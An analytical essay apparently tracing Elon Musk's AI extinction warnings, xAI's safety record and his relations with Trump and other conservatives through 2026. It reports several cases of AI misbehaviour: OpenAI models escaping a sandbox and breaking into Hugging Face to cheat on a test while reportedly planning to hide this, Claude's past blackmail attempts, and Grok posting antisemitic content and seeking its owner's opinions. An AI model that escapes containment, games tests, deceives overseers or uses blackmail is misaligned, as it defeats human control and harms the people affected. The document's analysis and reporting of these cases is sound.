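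By February Bannon was attacking Musk over technology as well. He told Billot that Musk wanted to impose "freak experiments" on the country and "play-act as God". He named AI, China and visas as the three issues on which he would not give way. He worried most about jobs, expecting AI to take entry-level technical and office work as well as blue-collar work, and complained that the country's richest people faced "no controls". Yet he was happy for Trump to use Musk against the federal bureaucracy in the meantime.

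A few months later Bannon sounded much more like someone warning of extinction. On his podcast he called Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, horsemen of the apocalypse. He said that irresponsible people were building AI for money, power and eternal life, and that "it must be stopped". Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025), which quoted Bannon, found that right-wing critics of Musk often brought up his 2014 remark about summoning the demon and his old profile picture, in which he wore armour with a satanic emblem. Musk had made the remark as a warning about other people's AI, but once he was building his own, critics could treat it as an admission about his own work.

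Bannon probably believed what he said about AI and also enjoyed using it against Musk. His programme had employed the writer Joe Allen since 2021 to cover transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, and Bannon kept campaigning against AI after Musk had left Washington. Salon suggested that AI might be just another issue in Bannon's power struggle with Musk, a theory supported by the fact that their dispute over visas came first.

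### Hawley and the religious case against AI

Other conservatives objected on religious grounds. In September the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of intellectuals and politicians close to the administration, gave nearly half its panels to technology. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, called for a holy war against AI developers, whom he described as "betrayers of our species". Speaking from the audience, he also confronted the chief technology officer of Palantir, a defence software company. According to Nguyen in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, the crowd applauded when Bannon closed the conference by comparing AI to a "bottomless pit".

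Dean Ball, who had left the White House by then, told Nguyen that social conservatives used to trust Grok more than other chatbots. He said they turned against Musk when xAI released sexual AI companions, and that they also disliked Musk's approach to having children. Ball thought they had rejected him permanently. That may be true of religious conservatives, but Trump shook Musk's hand within the month.

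Senator Josh Hawley had the most detailed programme. In his speech to the conference, he argued that AI would put millions out of work and make "tech barons" even more powerful. He wanted companies to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine, and he wanted only humans to drive cars and trucks. He also proposed that the government inspect every frontier AI system to understand what companies were planning.

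Hawley didn't name Musk, but a ban on driverless vehicles would have ruined Tesla's plans for robotaxis. His call for inspections, though, was close to what Musk had told the governors in 2017. *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), published by his office, publicised the passages on workers and children but left out the call for inspections. Later that month, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal turned that call into a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems for federal testing, including for loss of control.

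On the day of Hawley's speech, Trump hosted a dinner for technology executives and sat next to Mark Zuckerberg, as WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* noted. Musk said he was invited but could not attend.

### The October statement on superintelligence

On 22 October FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 pause letter, which had asked for six months, the statement set no time limit, but it covered only superintelligence. Stuart Russell argued that it just demanded adequate safety measures from an industry that admits its product might kill everyone, and was hardly a ban.

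Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed the most prominent signatories. Those from the right included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who had advised Trump. Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Moore said he wanted AI that cures diseases but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Compared with the Senate vote, these signatures are much better evidence that some conservatives had taken up the extinction warning, because FLI's stated reasons for the ban included loss of control and human extinction.

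On the same day, FLI released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Tegmark said that 95% didn't want a race to build it. He seems to have subtracted from 100% the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation, which wrongly counts everyone else, including people with no opinion, as opponents of a race.

Musk was not among the roughly two dozen signatories Hardin named. Steve Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter, signed this one too. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) led with Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted over 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the total above 50,000. A ban would have stopped xAI from building superintelligence, so Musk had an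 obvious reason not to sign, though he may have had others. Because he didn't sign, FLI also avoided the accusation that it was working for him.

### How Democrats quoted Musk

Democrats still quoted Musk, mostly about jobs. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, did so in a Guardian article titled *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He put Musk first among the billionaires shaping AI and quoted his prediction that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and make work optional. But Sanders relied on Geoffrey Hinton when he warned that humans could lose control of the planet, and he illustrated that danger with HAL, as Musk had.

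Sanders cited the jobs prediction again in a clip on X that The American Bazaar described. He put Musk first in a list of technology leaders to show that even the people building AI were warning of massive disruption. Senator Elizabeth Warren used a similar forecast to argue that the government should tax AI. In *Elon Musk sees a future where AI replaces HALF of all jobs*, from her office, she argued that if Musk was right, a handful of billionaires could end up with the country's wealth.

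Musk was selling robots and presented a world without work as a promise, so his forecast was less persuasive than a reluctant admission would have been. In remarks reported by Common Dreams, Sanders responded by asking how unemployed people would get the free housing and health care that Musk predicted. He also brought up Musk's spending to elect Trump. Democrats could treat Musk as an opponent and still use his forecast, which they presented as a warning.

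Sanders may have preferred Hinton to Musk on extinction because his readers disliked Musk. But Hinton was also a far better authority, and Sanders had just held a public discussion with him. Whatever his reason, a leading figure of the left repeated the claim that AI might take control from humans while Musk was one of its best-known believers. If Musk were pushing Democrats away, the climate precedent would predict the opposite. However, a few statements by two senators can't show what voters thought.

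### Musk's place on the right by December

The fight over state AI laws resumed in November. Trump's staff drafted an order to punish states that had passed them, and nearly every official carrying it out would have had to consult Sacks. The Verge joked that the draft gave power to a South African technology billionaire, but "not Elon Musk". Nguyen reported in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* that Bannon's wing of the party campaigned against Sacks. Trump signed a version of the order in December.

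Sacks had complained of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win regulation, a phrase quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Musk had helped fund that movement early on. But judging by his company, allies and renewed friendship with Trump, he belonged to the tech right by the end of 2025, although he did not speak for it on policy as Sacks did. He still disagreed with most of the tech right about extinction, but he was no longer visibly asking the government to act. The conservatives who were asking, Bannon above all, thought the government needed to restrain Musk, among others.

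## 2023 to 2026: building AI while warning about it

From late 2023, anyone who used X could see the AI Musk was building. This gave voters a reason to doubt his warnings whatever they thought of Trump, and it would have done so even if Musk had campaigned for Kamala Harris in 2024.

### Spectator or participant

Musk introduced xAI in a long talk on Twitter on 14 July 2023. He said that AI with human-like abilities looked certain to arrive, so he could be "either a spectator or a participant", and that spectators have little influence. He also wanted to prevent one company from dominating AI, which had been his reason for helping to start OpenAI. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) quotes Musk describing xAI as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

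This argument holds only if the race continues whatever Musk does and his joining makes it safer. He had decent evidence for the first condition, since no company had paused after the letter he signed that spring. The second is harder to believe, because xAI added a competitor to the race, just as OpenAI had.

Musk joined the AI race because he couldn't stop it. Dan Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser for a similar reason. He told Time that he expected Musk's money to make xAI a leading company anyway, and that he preferred to be there advising it.

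Musk was still giving the same explanation three years later, when his biographer Walter Isaacson interviewed him for a podcast released on 20 October 2026. In Huxiu's edited Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that the threat to human existence remains real but that no individual can call off a worldwide competition. In the Russian version in Kolinichenko's *Маск* (2026), he says more bluntly that there is nothing he can do to stop it.

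He also told Isaacson that the history was ironic. He said OpenAI's turn to commerce had set off the fiercest AI race yet, and that the race intensified again when some of its researchers left to found Anthropic, which was supposed to be the safe company. This is a fair account of how people worried about AI have sped up its development, and xAI is an obvious third example. Musk has also supplied Anthropic with computing power when it was short, after meeting its team to check whether any of them seemed evil to him.

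### How curiosity is supposed to save people

Musk said in 2023 that "the safest way to build an A.I." is to make it "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He gave Isaacson a fuller version of the theory.

Musk argued that developers must never train a model to accept two contradictory claims as true, because the strain would drive it mad. He gave the example of HAL, which was ordered to deliver its crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and could do both only by delivering them dead. He also said developers should make the model deeply curious about the universe. A curious model, he reasoned, would find a human civilisation more informative than a lifeless planet, especially if that civilisation was spreading to other worlds. It would therefore keep people alive even after they could no longer give it orders. Musk compared the result to a chimpanzee reserve, where humans set the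 boundary and mostly leave the animals alone.

Chimpanzees in a reserve do not control their future. Under Musk's theory, humans would likewise lose control permanently, and the aim is only to keep AI from killing them.

In August 2026, Musk told the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so his company had to build it before others did. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, which relied on a report by The Information, Landymore (2026) thought this made no sense, because it wouldn't matter who built AI first if nobody could control it.

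There is an answer, although Landymore found no sign that Musk had given it. Parents can't control their grown children, but how they raised them still matters. If the first superintelligent system keeps the values its makers gave it, people should care a great deal who those makers are. The plan then depends on the makers being able to give a system the values they choose.

Nobody knew how to do that in 2023. Nine days before Musk's talk, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of OpenAI had written that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling" a potentially superintelligent AI. Curiosity is no easier to instill than kindness, because training rewards a model for the behavior people observe, and a model can learn to give answers that look curious or honest without having the motive behind them.

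Being interesting is not much protection either. Scientists interested in chimpanzees have infected them with hepatitis, and people have cleared much of the forest where wild chimpanzees live. Some of Musk's early critics raised a different objection, which has little to do with extinction. They said that truth is hard to pin down and that people search for answers that confirm what they already think, as Hagy reported.

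Musk also suggested to Isaacson that a superintelligence might absorb the hostility in stories about machines destroying humanity. This sounds convenient for the owner of an AI company to believe, but it has some support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, Anthropic blamed its model Claude's past attempts at blackmail on internet text that portrayed AI as villainous or bent on survival. If Musk is right, his own remark about summoning the demon adds to the problem.

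### Ten or twenty per cent

At a Wall Street Journal conference in the spring of 2023, Musk said only that the danger was small but not zero. In March 2024 he gave a number, saying he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. He repeated that range at an investment conference in Riyadh that October, and in February 2025 he told Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was about 20%.

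Musk's estimates of the risk are guesses, and he took the first from Hinton. Oddly, they stayed at 10 or 20% between 2024 and 2025, even though AI improved enormously, Trump cancelled the federal safety rules and Musk's own company became one of the leading AI developers.

Musk's tone changed more than his estimate of the risk. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, which is consistent with a 20% chance of disaster. He had also "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that he called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying" during the same demonstration. In 2017 he had been asking governors for a regulator, but now he sounded as if he hoped to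 witness the outcome.

### Grok in July 2025

In late June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was too "woke" and relied too much on the established media, and he said xAI would retrain it, according to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. On 8 July it began praising Hitler, attacking Jews and calling itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on X.

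xAI deleted many of the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech. Later that week it apologised for what it called "horrific behavior". It blamed an update containing "deprecated code" that had left Grok open to copying other people's posts on X, extremist ones included, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. Musk gave a different explanation the next day. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through Grok's instructions, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", a post reproduced by Maginative.

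Engineers can remove a bad update in an afternoon, but they have to retrain the underlying model to fix a fault in it. The programmer Simon Willison at first blamed a published instruction that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Willison (2025) then passed on a colleague's objection that nobody can make other companies' models talk like Nazis by changing a line of instructions. If one line was enough to do this to Grok, xAI's safeguards were already unusually weak.

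xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the MechaHitler posts. Within days it had to explain another fault. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought about something, it sometimes reasoned that an AI has no opinions and went looking for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to agree with them. xAI published the correction, an added instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" (Willison). So a model that Musk had promised would seek the truth was asking its owner for it. The bug was easy to patch and rather funny. It was also a small example of the problem Sutskever and Leike had described, since xAI presumably hadn't wanted this and got it anyway.

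xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which developers normally describe their safety tests and the results. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) mentioned the omission alongside Musk's earlier claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" in a post quoted in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He said he had hesitated to criticise a competitor. Hendrycks replied on X that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results, so outsiders could not check his claim.

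### A safety framework and the people who left

In August 2025, about six weeks after launching Grok 4, xAI published a model card for it and a Risk Management Framework, its policy on which dangers would stop it from releasing a model. To address the danger Musk talks about most, xAI would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe under pressure.

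That threshold turns Musk's theory into company policy, but allowing an AI to lie up to half the time is lenient for a company that thinks lying AI is deadly. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues its own goals at people's expense. xAI had not answered this critique.

Some people who might have improved the framework left xAI. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder through whom Hendrycks had joined, left that August to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety research, and said a dinner with Max Tegmark had helped inspire him. By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had gone. Musk said he had reorganised the company to work faster and that this meant parting with some people. Former employees told The Verge that month that safety work there was dead, and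 one said Musk equated safety with censorship. Musk replied to critics on X that safety was everybody's job at xAI and that he didn't want a token department to reassure outsiders.

Musk's answer would be more convincing if the company's products had caused fewer problems, though people leave start-ups for many reasons and former employees can be bitter.

### The image scandal

Around New Year 2026, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The results appeared in public replies, often under the victim's own post. Regulators in Britain and California opened investigations.

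xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics took to mean that it was charging for the abuse. In mid-January it said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that users who created illegal material would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

This had nothing to do with extinction, but it may have damaged Musk's standing as a messenger more than any missing system card. Most voters don't know what a system card is, but they understand an AI that digitally undresses schoolgirls. Many of Trump's own supporters also take "AI safety" to mean protecting children.

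### Grades from an old beneficiary

FLI, which received Musk's first safety donation, publishes the most thorough outside comparison of AI companies. Twice a year, a panel of experts grades the companies after reviewing public documents and answers to a questionnaire. xAI got a D- in the first edition, in December 2024, according to the United Nations University. A year later it got a D and ranked fourth of eight companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

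Musk's AI company got an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026 and fell to seventh of nine companies. The table compares its grades with those of four rivals.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (score out of 4.3) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
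| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The panel found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or was doing any continuing work on existential risk. xAI's tests had "gaping holes", such as the lack of data on whether its models could do AI research, the ability that worries people who fear a runaway system. Its framework didn't say who could stop a release or what should happen if a model crossed a threshold, so crossing one didn't commit xAI to anything. The panel did see some useful thinking about threats in the framework, whereas DeepSeek and Mistral hadn't published one.

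FLI's methods give some reason to discount the F a little. FLI relies heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive company looks like a careless one. It also counts answering its own questionnaire and endorsing its own statement on superintelligence toward the information-sharing grade, although xAI did relatively well in that category. In this edition, FLI added two measures to the "current harms" category, one for major incidents and one for military use. xAI's drop therefore reflects changes in the criteria as well as in the company's conduct, though the image scandal would have hurt its grade under almost any criteria.

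xAI's failure to answer the questionnaire is harder to excuse. It had answered the questionnaire for every previous edition. It had also agreed in the spring to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models, so it wasn't refusing all scrutiny.

Musk's position on military AI has also changed considerably. In 2017 he asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. By 2026 xAI was committed to supplying AI to armed forces "without ideological constraints", a phrase the Future of Life Institute quoted. Its rivals had also moved towards military work, but Anthropic, at least, refused to let the Pentagon use its model without limits.

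### The trial in Oakland

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. He argued that he had donated to the nonprofit for the safe development of AI, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed that purpose by turning the organization into a business.

Musk testified that AI "could kill us all" and that the world should aim for *Star Trek* rather than *Terminator*. *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*, a column from TheStreet published by the Miami Herald, argued that the warning carried more weight because he gave it under oath. That seems doubtful, because a witness risks perjury by lying about facts, and no prosecutor could show that Musk didn't believe a prediction.

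The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, cut Musk off and called a break. Once the jury had left, she told him that he had made his "little statement" and was "not to talk about extinction again", the Center for AI Safety reported. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their founding agreement, and talk of everyone dying could only distract or frighten jurors. She did not rule on whether the danger was real.

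OpenAI's side told the jury that Musk had wanted power. Altman testified that Musk felt he needed "total control" of any for-profit company and had speculated about passing it on to his children. He also said that Musk had offered him a seat on Tesla's board as part of the plan to absorb OpenAI. As the defendant, Altman had every reason to present Musk this way, but the emails from 2017 and 2018 support the general claim that Musk wanted power. The evidence embarrassed OpenAI too. Brockman had written in his diary that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

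Musk's most damaging answer came when a lawyer asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, which means training its own model on their outputs to copy their abilities. Musk said that AI companies generally do this to one another, and when pressed he answered "partly". This was hard to reconcile with the idea that Grok would help protect humanity as a truthful alternative to ChatGPT.

On 18 May the jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously rejected the suit because Musk had waited too long to file it. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk had cared about safety. Musk said he had lost on a technicality and would appeal.

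### Does he mean it?

There is evidence for a cynical reading of Musk's warnings. They have often been useful against a competitor, as when he signed the pause letter while setting up xAI, or sued OpenAI in the name of safety. A panel of experts could find no real safety team at the one laboratory he controls, where acting on the warnings would require him to give something up. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports that, although he had been in the Oval Office for "big momentous decisions" during his months in the White House, he regretted not going back to building AI sooner.

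Even so, the least likely explanation is that Musk invented the warning cynically. He was giving it long before he had an AI company to promote, and he backed SB 1047 after he had one. He also told the audience at a chatbot launch that he had made his peace with the possibility that AI would turn out badly, which he didn't need to say to sell the product.

Musk's defence is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence regardless, it may be better for a frightened person to do it than a complacent one. This argument deserves a proper hearing because other people who are clearly sincere make it too, and Anthropic exists because of it. Isaacson concluded from his interviews that AI's builders feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause, according to the Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026).

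But this bet makes sense only if a company that fears AI is more careful than its competitors. Anthropic has at least earned the highest safety grades in a group that scored poorly overall. xAI's grades are far below those of OpenAI and Google, the two companies Musk entered the race to restrain. Musk could reply that making an AI truthful and curious matters more than publishing safety frameworks, but that argument depends on how Grok behaves. In July 2025, Grok was repeating extremists on X and checking what Musk thought.

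The remaining explanation, inconsistency, fits the record best. The race explains why xAI hurried, but not why it skipped steps that would hardly have slowed it down, such as publishing its test results at launch, deciding who could halt a release or filling in a questionnaire it had filled in before. OpenAI and Anthropic did most of this and stayed ahead. Musk seems to believe AI is dangerous but to act on that belief mainly when the AI is someone else's. His fatalism may let him do both, since a man who thinks he can't affect the outcome has little reason to be careful. That view is odd, though, because he owns one of the few companies that could affect it.

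FLI's panel found the same gap between reassuring statements and commercial conduct at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so someone who distrusts warnings from people who build AI has reason to distrust Altman and Demis Hassabis as well as Musk.

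## July to December 2026: the slowdown call and Trump's rejection

On 12 September 2026 Musk publicly agreed that AI companies had to slow down. Two days later Trump called the fear behind that idea a hoax. Musk's twelve years of warnings about AI now openly conflicted with his support for Trump, whose largest donor he had been in 2024.

### The interview in *The Economist*

On 23 July *The Economist* published an interview with Musk by its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes. He predicted that AI would be cleverer than people in about five years, and thought people were unlikely to still be in control in ten. He found it hard to imagine humans staying in charge of AI that surpassed them by far more than they surpass chimpanzees.

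According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript, Minton Beddoes asked Musk twice whether he still put the chance of killer robots ending humanity at 10 to 20%. Musk first said the risk was not zero but he had to take an optimistic view. The second time, he said everyone dies in the long run, and described the slow cooling that may one day end the universe. He neither repeated nor withdrew the number. She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of exploding and killing him. He said he would, and that all anyone could do was make a bad outcome less likely.

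The answer sounds brave, but unlike someone who boards a dangerous rocket, someone who builds dangerous AI also risks the lives of eight billion other people, and nobody has asked them.

He also said he sometimes thought that even if AI had a stop button, people shouldn't necessarily press it, because AI would most likely benefit everyone greatly. In 2023 he had signed a letter asking companies to pause training more powerful AI systems for six months.

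### Letting rivals test each other's models

To improve the odds, Musk proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and give one another a week or two with each new model before its release. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, quoted his argument that "competitors can keep each other honest". Musk thought a government official without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model was safe to release. He wanted the government to act only if a company failed to deal with a known problem.

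Musk added details in September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. A company would give rivals access to its model through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to the model without getting a copy, and each rival would run its own safety tests. Musk argued that developers overlook their own mistakes, as writers do when they proofread. A model repeatedly adjusted to do well on the same tests may also learn only to pass them, so unfamiliar tests from several companies should reveal more. His example was the American film industry, which set up its own ratings system under pressure from government censors, according to Wallstreetcn's report on the summit.

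The idea has some merit, because rival companies have the engineers and computing power to test each other's models thoroughly, and a strong incentive to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried a small version in 2025, when each tested the other's released models and published the results.

A company with a reason to find faults in a competitor's model also has a reason to exaggerate them, since delaying a rival's release by a few weeks could be worth a fortune. A handful of companies that repeatedly review one another may instead learn to go easy on each other. Musk didn't say who would settle a disagreement.

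Reviewers might also use their access to copy the model. Musk said that logs would expose anyone who tried. But he had testified in the spring that xAI had "partly" done the same to OpenAI, which could presumably keep logs as well.

No lab seems to have taken up the plan. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already shared information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But they did not share unreleased models, and xAI was not a member, as Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out. Musk could have started by joining, or by offering Grok to his rivals first.

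Musk's position on regulation had also changed greatly since 2017, when he asked the governors for a regulator that would slow all the companies down together. He now proposed that the companies check one another while the government waited. He said he had talked for hours with Demis Hassabis, who had just proposed an oversight body run jointly by government and industry, but Musk's own version relied mainly on industry. At the summit he acknowledged that Congress might eventually create a regulator.

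### The break-in at Hugging Face

Musk recorded the interview on a Monday. Before *The Economist* published it that Thursday, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment with no direct internet access. They had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did it to cheat on one of OpenAI's internal tests.

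Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called the attack a "wake-up call". Lawmakers including the Democratic congressman Greg Casar asked for more regulation. Musk posted "We are in the Singularity", probably referring to the point at which AI improves too fast for people to predict or control.

Musk later gave a more alarming account at the All-In Summit. He said that a swarm of AI agents had worked on Hugging Face for a week and gained administrator access to OpenAI's own servers, and that OpenAI hadn't noticed until the week was over. He said the agents' written reasoning included plans to keep people from finding out. Musk had fought OpenAI, a competitor, in court that spring, so he had no reason to play the incident down. But OpenAI had itself admitted the break-in, and reporters for the Associated Press (AP) wrote that the summer's hacks showed AI agents could conspire to deceive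 people.

The incident exposed a weakness in Musk's plan for rivals to review models in the last week or two before release. The models escaped during an internal test, which would normally take place before that review. The incident also gave people a reason to worry about losing control of AI even if they didn't trust Musk or hadn't heard of him.

### From a resignation to a hoax

In the second week of September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. It was so explosive because Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to give AI the right goals, agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.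 Musk had been warning about AI for twelve years, but Axios mentioned his estimate of up to 20% well down the article, as one of several.

Trump dismissed fears of extinction that same week and talked about America's lead over China. He spoke on Thursday 10 September as he left Dallas, where the Republicans held their midterm convention that week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

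On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to keep developing AI but improve its abilities more slowly, so that safety work could catch up. He cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build better AI, and worried that a swarm like the one in the attack could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic would start by giving outside evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings without the company's approval (Ough 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). Amodei also asked Washington to waive antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety, and he hoped for an eventual agreement that included China.

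Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right," according to Brewster (2026) in *'Dario is right'*. Both men also said they were willing to meet Amodei.

Someone suspicious of Musk could repeat the 2023 charge that a slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI would help xAI catch up. He had also been supplying Anthropic with computing power, so he had a business interest in getting on with Amodei. But the people who agreed with him this time had much more to lose. Altman ran one of the companies that would have to slow down, and 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the government to prepare ways of pacing AI.

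On Sunday reporters asked Trump about it at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject, saying they were "bringing up things that won't happen" (AFP, 2026, *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'*).

On Monday 14 September, Trump went much further in a string of posts on his network, Truth Social. According to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News, he wrote that AI taking over the world and "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. Walker's *Trump Claims the Only AI "Guardrail" Needed Is Himself* (2026) reports that he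 also called the people giving the warnings "traitors".

In one post, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason to distrust them, but it is a better reason to listen, because businesspeople usually exaggerate the safety of what they sell, and several of these leaders were warning that their products were dangerous. A cynic could answer that big companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller ones, or that talk of a godlike product impresses investors. At the time, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion.

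Trump singled out Amodei and Anthropic, boasting that his administration had already stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He does not seem to have criticized Musk, although AP reported that he was responding to Musk as well as Amodei and Altman.

### What Musk said he had meant

The day after those posts, Musk spoke at the All-In Summit, run by the podcast that David Sacks helped to found. The host asked whether he had meant that Amodei was right about the danger or about regulation. Musk said he had meant the danger. He added that he had tried to clarify this on X, but far fewer people had noticed. In his view, AI was already very dangerous, and the risk could grow exponentially as models improved. He thought the public should believe the many people at Anthropic and OpenAI who were saying that their own models were dangerous.

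The host wasn't convinced, and asked how AI that hacks computers could lead to everyone being dead. Musk suggested that an AI might gain control of military systems and launch a weapon. The host objected that those systems aren't connected to the internet. Musk replied that they presumably still get software updates now and then.

That is a reasonable point about military computers but a weak case for extinction. He had had twelve years to prepare an answer, and he could have said that an AI able to do most human work would not need to steal a weapon, because people would give it factories, laboratories and money.

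Musk was speaking from Memphis, where he was living in a trailer while he helped install more AI chips. Three days after he endorsed a slowdown, he was personally speeding up his own AI company's expansion. This didn't strictly contradict a call for slower progress, because chips can run existing models as well as train stronger ones.

Two days later, in *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026), who writes about threats to democracy, accused Musk and Altman of cowardice, saying neither had defended the slowdown since Trump rejected it. He contrasted them with Amodei, whose company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and had since clashed with the administration several times.

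Grech criticized Altman too harshly, since Altman said on television later that month that OpenAI was pacing its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model. Grech was also wrong that Musk had gone silent, because Musk had repeated at the summit that AI was very dangerous. But Wallstreetcn's abridged transcript of Musk's remarks there contains no mention of Trump, and Musk narrowed his agreement with Amodei to the one part that required nothing of the government.

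Musk does not appear to have answered Trump directly at any point up to December, even after Trump described warnings about both climate change and AI as hoaxes in September 2026. He had broken with Trump publicly before, over the Paris climate agreement in 2017 and a budget bill in 2025.

There are several possible reasons. Musk may have wanted to protect xAI's sales to the Pentagon, having seen how the administration treated Anthropic. He may have decided that he could do more good by keeping his access to Trump, which is similar to his argument for building AI. Or he may have agreed with Trump about regulation by then and thought the word "hoax" wasn't worth another feud. Musk hasn't explained himself, and nobody outside his circle can tell which of these reasons applied.

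### Who took which side

Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). That Monday, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was recording a podcast. Huang put him on speaker, and the two agreed that people were far too alarmed about AI. No Republican official seems to have cited Musk against the president.

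Some conservative outlets adopted Trump's line. WorldNetDaily, a right-wing site, said in a headline that he had shattered "apocalyptic A.I. fears" as a scam no different from the "Russia collusion" and impeachment hoaxes (Kovacs, 2026, *‘Deviants’ foul play’*). UnHerd, which publishes many conservative writers, took the slowdown call seriously. Ough thought Amodei's plan might last because it could keep legislators from imposing their own rules. But Ough was praising self-regulation, which doesn't amount to siding with Musk against Trump.

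Republicans who wanted limits on AI had spokesmen other than Musk. Steve Bannon had been attacking Musk's AI plans since early 2025, and he shared a Washington stage with Bernie Sanders that same month. People on the right who rejected Trump's view of AI could follow Bannon instead.

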